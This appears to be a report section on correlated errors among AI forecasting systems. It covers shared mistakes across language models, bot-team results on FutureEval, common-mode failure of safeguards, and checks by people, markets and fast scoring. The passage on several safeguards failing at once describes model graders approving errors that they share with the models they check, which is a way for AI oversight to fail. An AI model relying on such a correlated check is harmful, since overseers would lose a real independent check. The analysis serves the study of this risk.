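Averaging forecasts does not reduce a bias they all share. If every forecaster puts the chance of a break 10 points too low on average, their combined forecast is also 10 points too low on average. This bias doesn't appear in r, which measures only how errors vary together around their averages. Forecasters' errors could vary independently from question to question even if they all underestimate the chance of a break.

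### How similar the errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

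Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the link with accuracy, since good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that adjusts for chance agreement and also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Both studies used questions with known answers, so they are indirect evidence about forecasts.

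In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave for 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. The average was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably memorised.

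That number overstates how much the models' misjudgments had in common. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, so luck in the outcome counts as an error that all the models share. Suppose every event has a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters each state 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Their misjudgments are unrelated, but their errors by this definition have a correlation of 0.96. A correlation of 0.77 does imply that averaging the models would improve their Brier score very little, but that may be because of luck that no forecaster could have predicted.

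Spiro also found that all three models shared an unexpected bias toward Yes, overestimating its probability by 7 to 14 points on average. On most questions Yes means that something happens, so the models seem to have predicted too many events rather than too few. They were older models without search, and newer systems may behave differently.

### The team of 274 bots

In FutureEval's summer 2026 results, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while the team of the top ten scored −0.26. Wilson reports that teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored about −2, so even among good bots, most of the gain came from adding a second bot.

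Correlated errors would produce this result, but so could the weaker bots in the larger team, because adding poor forecasts to good ones can make an average worse even if every bot errs independently. The weaker bots would have to be very poor to explain the result alone. With independent, unbiased forecasts, a simple average of 274 bots would do worse than one of the top ten only if the average error variance of the 274 was more than 27 times that of the ten.

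A more ordinary possibility is that many weak bots make forecasts too close to 50%. A simple adjustment can correct this shared error, but not one caused by all the bots missing the same news. Comparing random teams of ten with larger random teams from the same pool would separate the effect of team size from that of skill. Measuring the bots' errors on each question would then show what those errors have in common.

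### How several safeguards could fail at once

In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when a shared cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. Suppose three checks each miss a coming break 20% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time. If a blind spot common to all three occurs 15% of the time and causes most of those misses, all three miss the break about 15% of the time, even though each check tested alone still has a 20% miss rate.

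Suppose agents based on a few leading AI models begin to automate office work faster than anyone expected. A government uses a forecaster built on one of those models to assess whether jobs are at risk. The forecaster relies on articles and company reports that similar models helped write, and it finds little evidence of change. Officials use a model from another company to check the analysis, but it makes the same mistake and so reaches the same conclusion.

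Evidence supports some of these links. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it failed to recognise correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Such a grader, if used to check forecasts, would tend to approve a common error and reject the one forecast that avoided it.

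Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, with each firm interviewing its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants independently and at random, the share would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so error may not explain the whole gap, but the result shows that 20 separate decisions can give applicants little protection against being rejected everywhere.

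Nobody has shown the whole chain in practice. The concern is an inference from separate findings, and how serious it is depends on how often people use similar models at every step.

### Different data and methods

The obvious remedy is to combine forecasters that are wrong for different reasons. Suppose the 274 bots with r = 0.6 have a combined error variance of 0.60, and a forecaster using a different method has a variance of 1.5, higher than that of any single bot. If its errors are independent of theirs, giving it a weight of 29% reduces the combined variance to 0.43, whereas adding thousands of similar bots would leave it at about 0.60.

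Evidence that this works for language models is mixed. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined forecasts from 15 models without search access and tested the results on 94 questions that had resolved after the models' training ended. The simple average had a Brier score of 0.313. Weights learned from earlier questions improved this to 0.241. The weights tended to be larger for models with unusual errors (a correlation of 0.48) but were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy.

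But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so most of the improvement could have come from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could also be due to chance.

Varied information may matter more than varied models. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. This doesn't prove that the extra sources improved the scores, because the winning bots' makers may also have been more skilled in other ways. The earlier gains from combining language models with markets and statistical models also suggest that varied information matters, but both results come from ordinary questions.

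Regime change further limits the benefit of using different forecasting methods, because they can still learn from the same past. A statistical model of wages and a language model may make unrelated errors in a normal year but both fail to predict the first year in which AI replaces large numbers of workers. The most useful addition would be data on the change itself, such as records of which tasks firms have handed to AI.

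### People and markets as checks

Human forecasters know things that models don't, and until recently they were much more accurate. In Douven's study, even market prices from the date each model's training ended had far better Brier scores than the models. The average forecast of all 15 models had a Brier score about twice that of the August 2025 market price (lower is better). In Spiro's study, the Metaculus community scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161, but only the people could follow the news. The FutureEval results show that people have lost most of this advantage over systems with search.

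People may also lose their independence by consulting AI. Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no further than the eventual outcomes could explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered only the first months of use, so it is weak evidence about forecasters who now use AI every day.

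People can share a model's errors without copying its answers. Across five subject areas, human biases from before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the models. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. Five areas are too few to establish this, but if it is right, someone who has never used AI could have the same blind spot.

Markets encourage people to look for shared errors, because traders can profit by betting against them. AI systems now trade in these markets too. Astral Codex Ten reports that the founder of one AI forecasting company claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. Successful AI traders probably make prices more accurate in normal times, but they also make prices a less independent check on AI forecasts.

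Market prices can also influence AI forecasts, because some AI forecasters, such as Cassi's, check their forecasts against those prices. Suppose human traders think an event has a 10% chance and an AI system's own analysis gives 2%. If the market price is the average of the traders' view and the AI forecast, and the AI forecast is the average of its own analysis and the market price, the price settles at 7.3% and the forecast at 4.7%. An observer would see rough agreement between the two, even though the traders' original estimate was five times the AI system's.

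### Fast scoring of short-term forecasts

Developers can also check forecasts that resolve within weeks and correct any shared bias they find. If events happen 30% of the time and forecasters say 20%, about 165 independent questions give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. One round of ForecastBench has 500 questions, so this should work well for ordinary subjects. It will take longer for questions about AI, whose outcomes tend to be correlated.

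Good short-term scores don't guarantee good long-term forecasts. In Merrill and colleagues' strategy games, stronger models did better at 30 turns and worse at 210, so a developer who chose a model by its early scores would have picked a worse long-term forecaster. Short-term questions are more useful if they track the feedback directly. A forecaster could predict what share of research tasks agents will complete next month and measure the error within weeks, but outsiders would depend on AI companies to measure the figures consistently and publish them.

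Fast scoring also can't detect a forecast that makes itself come true. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) treats detecting such effects as a separate problem from detecting ordinary changes in data. One direct test would be to publish forecasts for a random half of the banks, keep the rest secret, and compare how many banks fail in each group. This could work for banks with separate customers, or for hospitals and school districts, but not for forecasts about the world economy or the pace of AI research, where there is no second group to compare.
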